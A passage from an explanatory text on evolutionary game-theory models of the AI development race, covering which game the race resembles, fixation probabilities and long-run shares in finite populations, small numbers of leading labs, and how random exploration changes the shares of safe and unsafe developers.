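|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.70 | Bistable |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.51 | No gap |
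| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.28 | Stable mixture |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | Stable mixture |

Stronger enforcement makes unsafe development less attractive. Once detection exceeds about 15% per round, it also removes the tipping point, so the outcome no longer depends on how many developers were initially safe.

The pull towards the mixture is weak, however. The two types' payoffs never differ by more than about 0.13, and at the selection intensity of 0.1 that Han and colleagues use, developers copy each other almost at random. A small disturbance would take about 250 rounds of comparisons to shrink by half. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the types. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* notes that the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size and selection intensity. With only a handful of developers and selection this weak, it could therefore happen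 quickly. Han and colleagues leave such mixtures out of their long-run frequencies because they assume that new strategies appear so rarely that the population has always settled on one type before the next arrives.

#### Is the mixture good or bad?

Developers earn an average payoff of 1.14 in the mixture, compared with 1.005 if all are safe and 1.19 if all are unsafe. Imitation therefore keeps them from reaching the all-unsafe state, where they would earn more. Just above the mixture's range, with p_r between 0.41 and 0.45, imitation makes everyone safe even though the average payoff would still be higher if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in a late race may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking.

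This conclusion is based only on the developers' payoffs. If every setback also harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, as in the simple extension used earlier for the early race, the ranking at p_r = 0.35 reverses. All-safe development is still worth 1.005 per developer, while the mixture is worth about 0.88 and all-unsafe development about 0.55. The case for encouraging risk in a late race therefore depends on setbacks mostly harming the developers themselves.

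#### Could an early race have a stable mixture after all?

Detection does not produce a mixture in the early race because it does not change the final prize. A different rule about the prize would produce one. Suppose a setback does not destroy the prize, so a developer still in the race collects all of it whenever its rival suffers one, and suppose two unsafe developers suffer setbacks independently.

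At p_r = 0.6, a safe developer with an unsafe rival now earns about 60.6 per round, against 48.8 for an unsafe developer with an unsafe rival. Safe newcomers can therefore invade an unsafe population, and unsafe newcomers can still invade a safe one because T and R have not changed. The population settles at about 54% safe, and a stable mixture exists for p_r between about 0.54 and 0.665. As in the late race, the mixture arises because safe developers gain what unsafe rivals lose. The absence of mixtures from the early race therefore results from assuming that a disaster destroys the prize for everyone.

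### Which game is the AI race?

People who doubt that developers or countries will ever agree to slow down often call the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma, where T > R > P > S and racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also pairs capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013), this is the hardest symmetric two-strategy game for cooperation in large well-mixed populations, because defection takes over from any starting mix of the two strategies.

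The main alternative is the Stag Hunt, also called a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit otherwise. For the AI race, this would mean R > T and P > S, with R > P, so each developer's best reply is to match the other's choice of restraint or racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, defend this view for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept the usual argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But they argue that this same power would make it dangerous to build. A rival might start a war to stop the project, losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it,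 and even a controlled system would give very few people enormous power at home. A state that understood these dangers would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

They illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for mutual racing. A state that races alone gets 2 and its restrained rival gets 0 (their printed table swaps these two payoffs, but only this order fits their text). The tipping point is then one ninth, so a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. This is why they think treaty verification could work even if it is far from perfect. The low figure depends on how much worse they take mutual racing to be than mutual restraint, which advocates of racing dispute.

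*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly for a different reason, that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with simultaneous choices, one side's decision cannot affect the other's. If rivals watch and respond to each other, they are no longer choosing between two fixed actions, and the two-by-two matrix leaves out part of the game.

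#### One model, several games

The early race contains both games, and others besides. Which one the developers are playing depends on the probability of a setback.

| p_r | Order of payoffs | Game | Result of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.34 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock | Unsafe takes over, and developers gain |
| 0.34 to 0.665 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's Dilemma | Unsafe takes over, and developers lose |
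| 0.665 to 0.992 | R > T > P > S | Stag Hunt | Depends on the starting shares |
| Above 0.992 | R highest, S > P | Harmony | Safe takes over |

In Deadlock, both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the developers themselves face no dilemma. In Harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does. The late race with detection has a stable mixture with a less familiar order, S > P > T > R, which is Chicken with the roles reversed. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the worst result is that neither does. Here the safe developer is like the driver who goes straight. It does best when its rival is unsafe, and two safe developers earn less than any other pair.

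In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the type of game depends on whether one counts a single round or the whole race. The payoffs of a single round form a Deadlock when the risk of a setback is left out. For a whole race with only the two unconditional types, they calculate that all-unsafe is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk is below 0.515, and all-safe is the only one if it is above 0.921. Between these values both are equilibria, separated by an unstable mixture. Their three treatments had maximum risks of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so with these two types the first was a Deadlock and the other two were Stag Hunts. The tipping point, calculated from their payoffs, was about 68% safe at a maximum risk of 0.6 and 3% at 0.9.

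Models with very different assumptions go through a similar sequence. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that whoever builds superintelligence either wins control or, with probability q, loses control of it and dooms both sides. If neither side builds it, both get zero. Building it alone is worthwhile only if (1 − q) times the value of winning exceeds q times the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for q below 10% and a Stag Hunt above that. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to fear losing. A reader objected in the comments that leaders who hope AI will let them live far longer may value winning much more than the post assumes.

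*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) fixes the probability of losing control at 15% for a state that races and wins, and varies the harm from losing control. For two equally capable states, with no benefit for the loser and little uncertainty about who will win, the paper's formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if this harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, and above that only mutual pausing is. If one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, which the race game with identical developers cannot represent.

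*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a comparable choice for two firms that can change speed at any moment. The firms advance their capabilities while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and they risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety. They can race, or they can pace, which means slowing down to let safety catch up. The paper focuses on equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while, because that firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

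This doesn't settle which game describes the real race, because nobody has measured how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. It does suggest that much of the disagreement about the game comes from different assumptions about those two quantities. Despite its pessimistic title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation between countries becomes more stable once the perceived costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first.

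#### What the answer changes

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a Stag Hunt is easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because any change in payoffs or probabilities that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse. In the population model, the difference shows up when an intervention ends. Suppose a government pays developers to be safe until 90% of them are, and then stops. At p_r = 0.6, in the Prisoner's Dilemma range, the remaining unsafe developers earn more than the safe ones, so unsafe development takes over again. At p_r = 0.7, in the Stag Hunt range, 90% is above the tipping point of 81%, so the remaining unsafe developers become safe without further payment.

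If the government had stopped at 75%, though, its effort would have been wasted at p_r = 0.7 and more than enough at p_r = 0.9. The equilibrium models give the range of risks in which the race is a Stag Hunt, where both racing and restraint can last, but a government planning such a policy would also need to know where the tipping point is and how many developers are already safe.

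## Finite populations, chance and long-run shares

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out, and a strategy spreads only if it earns more than average. When the number of developers, Z, is limited, chance can change the outcome. A developer may copy a rival that is doing worse, and the only developer using a profitable new strategy may drop it before any other adopts it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* points out that in a finite Prisoner's Dilemma, a single cooperator has a small chance of converting a whole population of defectors.

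If nobody tries new strategies, imitation in a finite population always ends with everyone using the same one. The race papers therefore calculate how likely each strategy is to replace each of the others, and then how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run.

### The chance that a newcomer takes over

Suppose that j of the Z developers are unsafe. Developers do not race against themselves, so an unsafe developer has j − 1 unsafe rivals and Z − j safe ones. In the notation used above, R and S are a safe developer's payoffs with a safe and an unsafe rival, and T and P are an unsafe developer's. The average payoffs are then

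unsafe: [(j − 1)P + (Z − j)T] / (Z − 1)

safe: [jS + (Z − j − 1)R] / (Z − 1).

Let Δ_j be the first minus the second. At each step, one randomly chosen developer compares itself with another and decides by the Fermi rule whether to copy it. The number of unsafe developers rises by one if a safe developer copies an unsafe one, and falls by one if an unsafe developer copies a safe one. Both kinds of comparison are equally common, so only the copying probabilities matter:

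chance of a fall / chance of a rise = [1 + exp(−βΔ_j)] / [1 + exp(βΔ_j)] = exp(−βΔ_j).

Now let φ_j be the chance that j unsafe developers eventually become Z. We know that φ_0 = 0 and φ_Z = 1. For any number in between, φ_j is the average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), weighted by the chances that the next change is a rise or a fall. Rearranging this gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = exp(−βΔ_j) × (φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

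Each additional unsafe developer thus raises the chance of a takeover by exp(−βΔ_j) times the previous increase. The first increase is φ_1 itself, and all Z increases must add up to one, so

φ_1 = 1 / [1 + exp(−βΔ_1) + exp(−β(Δ_1 + Δ_2)) + … + exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_(Z−1)))].

This is the fixation probability of a single unsafe newcomer. At β = 0, developers copy at random and every term in the denominator is one, so the fixation probability is 1/Z. This "neutral" value is a benchmark, because if a strategy's fixation probability is higher than 1/Z, the difference is due to its payoffs.

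In the example race with p_r = 0.6 and 100 developers, a lone unsafe developer earns about 10 more per round than its safe rivals, and its lead grows as others copy it. Its fixation probability is about 65% at β = 0.1 and 11% at β = 0.01. Even a strategy that earns more at every mix therefore often dies out by bad luck, nearly always in the first few steps, when only a handful of developers use it. (As before, the worked figures are calculations from the published payoff formulas, here with no detection.)

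### Comparing the two directions

The same derivation gives the fixation probability of a safe newcomer among unsafe developers. Safety takes over from Z − 1 unsafe developers whenever they fail to convert the last safe one, which happens with probability 1 − φ_(Z−1). That is the last of the Z increases, and it equals φ_1 × exp(−β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_(Z−1))). Dividing by φ_1 removes the complicated denominator, and adding up the payoff gaps leaves

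safe newcomer's chance / unsafe newcomer's chance = exp{β[(Z/2)(R + S − T − P) − R + P]}.

This ratio is exact for any population size and selection intensity. When Z is large, the term with Z/2 outweighs the rest, so a safe newcomer has the better chance if

R + S > T + P.

Game theorists then call safety risk-dominant. Dividing both sides by two shows that a risk-dominant type earns more against an even mix of the two types. In a bistable population, fewer than half of the developers need to adopt it to reach the tipping point. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* notes that this link between risk dominance and fixation holds at every selection intensity under the Fermi rule, but derives it only for weak selection under another standard process, the Moran process.

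In the early race, the prize is so large that we can drop the market terms and the safety cost. R is then B/(2W), S is zero, T is (1 − p_r)sB/W and P is half of T. Safety is risk-dominant if

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3sB/(2W), or p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 the threshold is about 0.78. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against another safe developer and nothing against an unsafe one.

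A risk-dominant strategy can still have a poor chance of taking over. According to the same review, in a large bistable population with very weak selection, a single newcomer's strategy has a better than neutral chance (1/Z) of taking over only if its tipping point is below one third of the population. This is because, over a whole invasion starting from one newcomer, the invaders meet their own type about a third of the time. In the early race, unsafe newcomers meet this condition if p_r is below about 0.73, and safe newcomers meet it if p_r is above about 0.83. Between these values, neither type of newcomer has a better than neutral chance, so the established strategy has the advantage.

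### From takeovers to long-run shares

Fixation probabilities describe what happens after a newcomer appears. Developers in the race papers very rarely try a random strategy, so the population nearly always consists of one type and occasionally switches to another.

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each move depends only on the current state. The states are "all safe", "all unsafe" and so on. With n types, the chance of moving from one state to another is the new type's fixation probability divided by n − 1, because the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the other types.

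With two types, the long-run shares follow from a simple balance. Over a long period, the population must move from all-safe to all-unsafe as often as it moves back, so

share of time all-safe / share of time all-unsafe = safe newcomer's chance / unsafe newcomer's chance.

The right-hand side is the exponential formula derived above. These shares of time are the stationary distribution of the chain. For three or more types, finding the shares requires solving a small set of linear equations, which state that the total flow into each state equals the total flow out of it.

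*Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proved that this shortcut gives the right answer as the exploration rate approaches zero. For a positive exploration rate it is an approximation, and *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) cites an upper limit on the rate of about 1/(Z ln Z), which is 0.2% for Z = 100 developers. The method is still in regular use. *Trust or Check?* (2026), for example, applies it to a population of AI users with five strategies and a population of AI creators with two.

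Fudenberg and Imhof also give an example in which population size changes which strategy is most common over time. The game has three strategies, each stable against the other two. With 10 players, the population spends 72% of its time with the first strategy and 22% with the third. With 50 players, it spends 8% with the first and 92% with the third. A result for one population size may therefore not hold for another, even if the payoffs are identical.

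#### How to read the arrow diagrams

The race papers present their results as diagrams of circles joined by arrows. Each circle is a population of one type, labelled with its long-run share as a percentage. An arrow from AS to AU means that an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe population more easily than a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe one. Han and colleagues leave out the weaker direction to keep the diagrams clear. A dashed line joins two types that replace each other only by chance, each with the neutral probability 1/Z.

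For instance, their diagrams of the early race include a conditionally safe type (CS), which opens with SAFE and then copies its rival's last move. AS and CS developers always play SAFE with each other and earn the same, so the link between these types is neutral. At p_r = 0.9, the arrows lead from AU to both safe types, and by calculation the population spends about half its time in each safe type. At p_r = 0.6, the arrows lead from both safe types to AU, where the population stays almost permanently.

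The arrows do not show how long a change takes. An arrow can point from AS to AU even if the first unsafe developer earns less than its safe rivals and takes over by luck, as long as a safe newcomer would be even less likely to take over a population of unsafe developers.

### The three zones of the early race

Han and colleagues divide the early race into three zones using the threshold for risk dominance, 1 − 1/(3s), and the threshold for the developers' collective interest, 1 − 1/s. The zones are shown here for s = 1.5.

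| Zone | Setback probability p_r | Better for the developers | Prevails in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | All safe | Unsafe |
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | All safe | Safe |

They conclude that an early race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, developers become safe without it, although encouragement may speed up the change. In the innovation zone, forcing developers to be safe would reduce their average payoff. Adding CS does not move the boundaries between these zones, because a CS developer responds to an unsafe rival only after the first round, when it has already fallen behind and will lose the prize.

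The dilemma zone spans a range of setback probabilities 2/(3s) wide, so it is widest when unsafe work is only slightly faster. At s = 1.1, it runs from 0.09 to 0.70. At s = 3, it runs from 0.67 to 0.89, and most of the range below it belongs to the innovation zone. A larger speed advantage shrinks the dilemma zone because it makes large risks profitable for the developers as a group. The name "innovation zone" can mislead, since the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders.

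The dilemma zone includes two of the games described earlier. Up to about 0.665 the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and between 0.665 and 0.78 it is a Stag Hunt in which unsafe development is risk-dominant. Only in the Stag Hunt range could a temporary programme have a lasting effect, at least until enough developers had tried the unsafe strategy by chance.

### The late race, where the dilemma reverses

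In the late race, with a million rounds, Han and colleagues again find three zones, but the problem in the dilemma zone is reversed, as developers there settle on safety even though they would earn more if all were unsafe. The researchers would encourage risk-taking in this zone.

The calculation involves three thresholds. Developers gain more from all-safe development than from all-unsafe development if p_r exceeds 1 − (b − 2c)/[b(1 − p_fo²)], where b is the market benefit per round, c the cost of safety and p_fo the detection probability per round. The other two thresholds are the points where AS and CS become risk-dominant against AU. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, their formulas give the following values.

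| Detection probability per round | All-safe pays more if p_r is above | AS prevails over AU if p_r is above | CS prevails over AU if p_r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

Without detection, and with only the two unconditional types, the late race has an ordinary dilemma. At setback probabilities between 0.50 and 0.64, unsafe development prevails although developers would earn more if all were safe. The reversed dilemma needs either conditionally safe developers (CS) or a fair amount of detection. CS does well in a long race because it loses market share to an unsafe rival in only one round, after which it works as fast as the rival and no longer pays for safety. It therefore prevails over AU from a setback probability of 0.25, although developers would earn more if all were unsafe up to a probability of 0.50.

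Detection has a similar effect on AS. Once the authorities catch unsafe work in more than about 17% of rounds, AS prevails over AU at some levels of risk where all-unsafe development would pay more. Han and colleagues find that less monitoring would raise developers' payoffs in this late dilemma zone. Heavy monitoring removes the zone by making all-safe development pay more than all-unsafe development, but average payoffs are then lower. They add that if caught developers also lose their market income in all later rounds, the late race turns out as if detection were certain.

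If setbacks also reduce the safe rival's payoff, unsafe development becomes more common in the late race, because being safe no longer protects a developer from the harm. The reversed dilemma then shrinks and eventually disappears, which the researchers count as an improvement in social welfare. This conclusion is strange for disasters that spread, and it follows from counting only the developers' payoffs and comparing only all-safe with all-unsafe populations.

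The single-type method also describes a late race differently from the replicator equation. With detection at 30% and p_r = 0.35, the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture with 58% of developers safe. At β = 0.1 and Z = 100, the Markov chain gives a population that is entirely safe about 55% of the time and entirely unsafe the other 45%. The average safe shares are close, but the Markov chain implies long periods when customers cannot find a safe developer, which never happens in the stable mixture.

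### What the long run leaves out

At p_r = 0.7, the early race has a tipping point at 81% safe, and an all-safe population recovers from small disturbances. But with β = 0.01 and Z = 100, the exponential formula gives odds of about 0.00014, so the population is all-safe only about 1/7,000 of the time.

The two results are compatible because both the all-safe and all-unsafe states are hard to leave, but the all-unsafe state is harder. A lone unsafe developer earns about 5 less than its safe rivals, and its strategy becomes profitable once 19 of the 100 developers use it. A lone safe developer earns about 23 less than its unsafe rivals, and its strategy becomes profitable only once 81 developers use it. Chance can easily raise the number of unsafe developers to 19 but very rarely raises the number of safe developers to 81. At β = 0.01, an unsafe newcomer has a 1.7% chance of taking over, above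 the neutral 1%, even though it begins at a disadvantage.

The next table shows how many newcomers must appear, on average, before one of them takes over.

| At p_r = 0.7, with 100 developers | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe newcomers needed to overturn all-safe | 60 | 1,100 |
| Safe newcomers needed to overturn all-unsafe | 440,000 | 4 × 10^41 |

If one developer tries the other strategy every month and takeovers are quick, then at β = 0.1 an all-safe population would last about 90 years, and an all-unsafe one would last many times the age of the universe. Developers who began safe might well stay safe for longer than anyone needs to plan for, even though the stationary distribution correctly implies that unsafe development wins in the long run.

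The compliance zone has the same problem in reverse. At p_r = 0.9, the population is safe practically all of the time in the long run, but one that starts out unsafe has to wait for about 60 safe newcomers at β = 0.01, and about 6,600 at β = 0.1, before it becomes safe. With one newcomer a month, that takes five years and 550 years respectively. Han and colleagues' conclusion that the compliance zone needs no regulation therefore holds only for the long run. A government facing unsafe developers and a 90% chance of ruin would have good reason to intervene, because the model implies that the developers could stay unsafe for centuries, even though safe developers would do better once enough of them had switched.

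#### When β = 0.01 is not weak

Researchers often choose a small β to represent weak selection. At β = 0.01, a developer has a 52.5% chance of copying a rival who earns 10 more, which is close to a coin toss. But a newcomer needs at least 99 successful steps to take over a population of 100, and the small biases accumulate. This is why the unsafe newcomer at p_r = 0.6 has an 11% chance of taking over instead of 1%, and why the odds at p_r = 0.7 are so lopsided.

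Selection is weak only if β times the population size times a typical payoff gap is well below one. Payoffs in the early race are around 50 and the gaps between them are often 10 or more, so for 100 developers β would have to be well below 0.001. Even at β = 0.001, with p_r = 0.7, the population would be all-safe about 29% of the time, 2,000 times as often as at β = 0.01.

Han and colleagues varied β from 0.001 to 0.1 in the early race and report that their zones hold throughout. The boundaries stay in nearly the same place because β multiplies the whole exponent and cannot change its sign, but β does affect how sharply behaviour differs on either side. When p_r rises from 0.75 to 0.8, the share of time the population is all-safe rises from 4% to 92% at β = 0.01, but only from 42% to 56% at β = 0.001. A map of the zones shows both changes as a move from dilemma to compliance.

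Values of β are not directly comparable between these papers, because *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* adds up each player's payoffs over all its meetings, while the race papers average them. With 100 players, β = 0.01 for summed payoffs has the same effect as β = 0.99 for averaged payoffs.

### Only a handful of leading labs

The race papers usually set the population size Z at 100, but only a few companies are building the most advanced AI systems. This matters even without chance, because in a small population each developer's strategy noticeably changes the mix of rivals the others face. If one of five developers is unsafe, it meets four safe rivals, while each safe developer meets three safe rivals and the unsafe one, to which it loses the prize.

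At p_r = 0.7, the lone unsafe developer among five earns 45.7, the same as in a large population. Its safe rivals average 38.4, compared with about 51 in a large population, so it earns more than they do and others copy it. The all-safe state recovers from small disturbances in a large population, but with five developers it does so only if p_r is above about 0.75.

This happens under imitation because a developer that harms its rivals looks more successful in comparison, even if its own payoff has not improved. In this example, the unsafe developer would have earned 51 by staying safe, so it has made itself worse off and is still the one to copy. Developers that calculated their best response would not make this mistake.

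To find the new boundary of the compliance zone, set the exponent in the exact ratio to zero and again drop the market terms and the safety cost. Safety has the better chance if

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / [s(3Z − 2)].

As Z grows, the fraction approaches the earlier result, 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the boundary rises to about 0.85 for five developers. For two developers, the formula gives a boundary of one, because the safe developer always loses the prize to its only rival and so its strategy always looks worse. The collective threshold does not change, so the dilemma zone is wider when there are fewer developers.

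Chance also affects small populations more. The next table gives the threshold for several population sizes and the share of time the population is all-safe at β = 0.01.

| Developers (Z) | Safety has the better chance if p_r is above | Time all-safe at p_r = 0.7 | Time all-safe at p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 33% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 24% | 73% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 12% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.01% | Over 99.99% |

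With five developers at p_r = 0.7, a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population 13% of the time, compared with about once in 440,000 attempts with 100 developers. Having fewer developers moves the threshold against safety but also makes either outcome less certain, and at p_r = 0.7 the second effect is much larger. A larger β would restore most of the certainty. At β = 0.1, five developers would all be safe 0.08% of the time at p_r = 0.7 and 94% of the time at p_r = 0.9. Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to each other's profits, so the model gives no firm forecast for so small a group.

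Long-run shares also depend on whether some experiments are more common than others, as Fudenberg and Imhof stress, and in a small group the effect is large. If unsafe developers tried safety ten times as often as safe ones tried unsafe development, the odds of safety would be ten times as high. At p_r = 0.7 and β = 0.01, this would raise the share of time when all developers are safe from 33% to 83% in a group of five. In a group of 100, the increase would be from 0.014% to 0.14%, which makes no practical difference.

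The choice of which types to include can also affect the results. In the race papers, a developer that explores picks each of the other types with equal probability. Adding CS therefore halves the chance that an exploring safe developer tries AU, while an exploring unsafe developer still always tries a safe type. With five developers, this alone raises the share of time without unsafe development from a third to about a half, even though CS earns almost the same as AS in the early race.

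Han and colleagues describe races for supremacy in many domains, not only among the leading labs. Some of these races may have dozens of serious competitors, so Z = 100 is defensible for, say, medical imaging software. It is harder to defend for the race that worries people most, the one to build the most powerful general systems. If a few companies run that race only once, they will never reach the long run that the stationary distribution describes, and the outcome will depend mainly on how they start and which of them changes strategy first.

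## Random exploration and lasting mixtures

The replicator equation leaves out exploration, and the single-type method assumes that it almost never happens. Real companies may experiment more often. A new chief executive, for example, may care about safety or speed regardless of rivals' results. The exploration rate μ is the probability that a developer reconsidering its strategy picks one at random instead of comparing itself with a rival. A small amount of exploration can keep a losing strategy in the population indefinitely, and slightly more can change which strategy wins.

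### The replicator-mutator equation

The standard way to add exploration to the replicator equation comes from biology, where offspring sometimes differ from their parents. Duong and Han (2019), in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, write it as

dx_i/dt = the sum over all j of x_j π_j q_ji − x_i π̄.

As before, x_j is the share of type j, π_j is its payoff and π̄ is the population's average payoff. Type j produces offspring at rate x_j π_j, and the mutation probability q_ji is the chance that a type j parent's offspring is type i. The sum is therefore the total rate at which new members of type i appear. The last term, x_i π̄, reduces every type's share by the same proportion so that the shares still add up to one. If offspring always have their parent's type, this is the ordinary replicator equation.

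Suppose there are two types, and each offspring has a probability q of being the other type. Writing x for the unsafe share and Δ for the unsafe payoff advantage, the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ + q[(1 − x)π_safe − xπ_unsafe].

In this version, types with higher payoffs also produce more mutants. This makes sense for animals but less sense for companies, which may experiment whether or not they are profitable. It also means, oddly, that a population of only defectors never changes at any mutation rate, because Duong and Han set the payoff of two defectors to zero, which leaves defectors with no offspring and so no mutants.

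For imitating developers it is more natural to separate the two processes. With probability 1 − μ, a developer follows the Fermi rule. With probability μ, it picks one of the two types at random, possibly the one it already uses. Exploration then turns safe developers unsafe at a rate of μ(1 − x)/2 and unsafe ones safe at a rate of μx/2. The difference is μ(1/2 − x), so

dx/dt = (1 − μ)x(1 − x)tanh(βΔ/2) + μ(1/2 − x).

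The exploration term moves the population towards an even split between safe and unsafe developers, and does so faster the further the population is from that split. If every developer is unsafe, imitation has no effect, but exploration still reduces the unsafe share at a rate of μ/2. A population of only one type is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

### Safe developers who survive at a loss

In the early race with p_r = 0.6, imitation alone removes always-safe developers completely. Now let β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05, the values that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their participants' choices, but keep the payoffs of the example race. (The figures in this section are again calculations from the published payoff formulas, unless a source is named.)

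When 84% of developers are unsafe, they earn 35.6 on average and the safe ones earn 8.7. The gap of 27 gives tanh(βΔ/2) = 0.134, so imitation raises the unsafe share by 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.134, or 1.7 percentage points per round of comparisons. Exploration lowers it by 0.05 × 0.34, which is also 1.7 points, so the population settles with about 16% of developers safe. If the safe share falls below this, exploration adds safe developers faster than imitation removes them. In a population of 100, chance would move the share up and down by roughly 8 points.

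Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2021), in *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates*, describe how exploration in a well-mixed population turns a game that defectors would otherwise take over into one where both types coexist. The losing type's share depends on how strong exploration is relative to selection. When the exploration rate μ is small, the safe share is roughly proportional to it, at about μ / [2 tanh(β(P − S)/2)], where P and S are the payoffs of an unsafe and a safe developer facing an unsafe rival.

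| Exploration rate μ | Safe share at β = 0.01 | Safe share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 16% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 39% | 12% |

The safe share also depends on how a model defines exploration. In many models, an exploring developer always switches to a different type. With two types, this doubles the exploration term and raises the safe share at β = 0.01 and μ = 0.05 from 16% to 27%. Values of μ from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

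### How exploration can remove a stable state

At p_r = 0.7, where the early race is bistable, adding exploration at β = 0.1 moves all three rest points.

| Exploration rate μ | Mostly safe stable state | Tipping point | Mostly unsafe stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% unsafe | 19% unsafe | 100% unsafe |
| 2% | 5% unsafe | 15% unsafe | 99% unsafe |
| 3% | None | None | 98% unsafe |

As the exploration rate increases, the mostly safe state and the tipping point move closer together, and at about 2.7% they meet and disappear. If the rate rose from 2% to 3%, an industry that was 95% safe would end up 98% unsafe, even with the same payoffs and risk. Returning to 2% would not restore safety, because the population would by then be far past the tipping point. At β = 0.01, where payoffs influence developers less, an exploration rate of only 0.28% removes the mostly safe state.

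At p_r = 0.9, exploration helps safety instead. At β = 0.1, the unsafe state disappears once the exploration rate passes about 3.1%, and the population then becomes about 98% safe. With one newcomer a month, the single-type method gave an average wait of 550 years for the same change.

The state that survives is always the one in which the risk-dominant type, meaning the type that earns more against an even mix, has the majority. This is because exploration has no net effect when the population is evenly split, so the population moves from there towards the risk-dominant type.

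This may matter for a young industry because, as Pinheiro and colleagues note, people often explore a lot in a new environment and less as they learn. If AI developers did the same, heavy exploration at first would keep the population near an even split. As exploration faded, the population would drift towards the risk-dominant type and stay there. At p_r = 0.7 this would lead to unsafe development, even though an industry that started out safe and explored little could have remained safe.

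Stable states can also disappear in the payoff-weighted equation. Duong and Han show that a Stag Hunt with mutation can have three rest points (two of them stable) or fewer, depending on the payoffs and the mutation rate. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics*, make one of the payoffs random, since in practice nobody knows payoffs exactly. They prove that the probability of exactly two rest points in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt rises with the mutation rate, starting from zero. When there are exactly two, the all-defector state is unstable and the only stable state is a mixture.

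### Three meanings of "60% safe"

A model can produce a result of 60% safe developers for at least three reasons, which have different implications. The output may not show which one applies.

Each type may earn more than the other when it is rare, as in the late race with detection. Both types then earn the same at the rest point, and the mixture would persist in a large population even if all exploration stopped.

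Exploration can also maintain a mixture when one type earns less than the other, by replacing the developers that the lower-earning type loses. In the example at p_r = 0.6, safe developers earn about a quarter of what unsafe ones do and would die out if exploration stopped. A regulator that saw safe companies surviving in such a market might wrongly conclude that safety was competitive.

Finally, the figure may be an average over time. The population might be entirely safe 60% of the time and entirely unsafe the rest, with hardly any mixed periods. The share of safe developers on any given day would then almost never be 60%.

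Population size helps determine whether exploration produces a lasting mixture or long periods with a single type. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2006) studies this with a process of births and deaths. If there are two types and payoffs have no influence, a population of N is usually mixed when the mutation rate is above 1/(N + 2), and mostly near one of the single-type states when the rate is lower. This critical rate is about 1% for 100 developers and 14% for five.

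They also simulate a Prisoner's Dilemma in two populations with the same mutation rate. With 50 players, the most common state is all defectors. With 10,000, the population stays around 14% cooperators, as the replicator-mutator equation predicts. Five leading AI companies might therefore alternate between all-safe and all-unsafe periods at an exploration rate that would keep a large industry permanently mixed.

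### How rare is rare enough?

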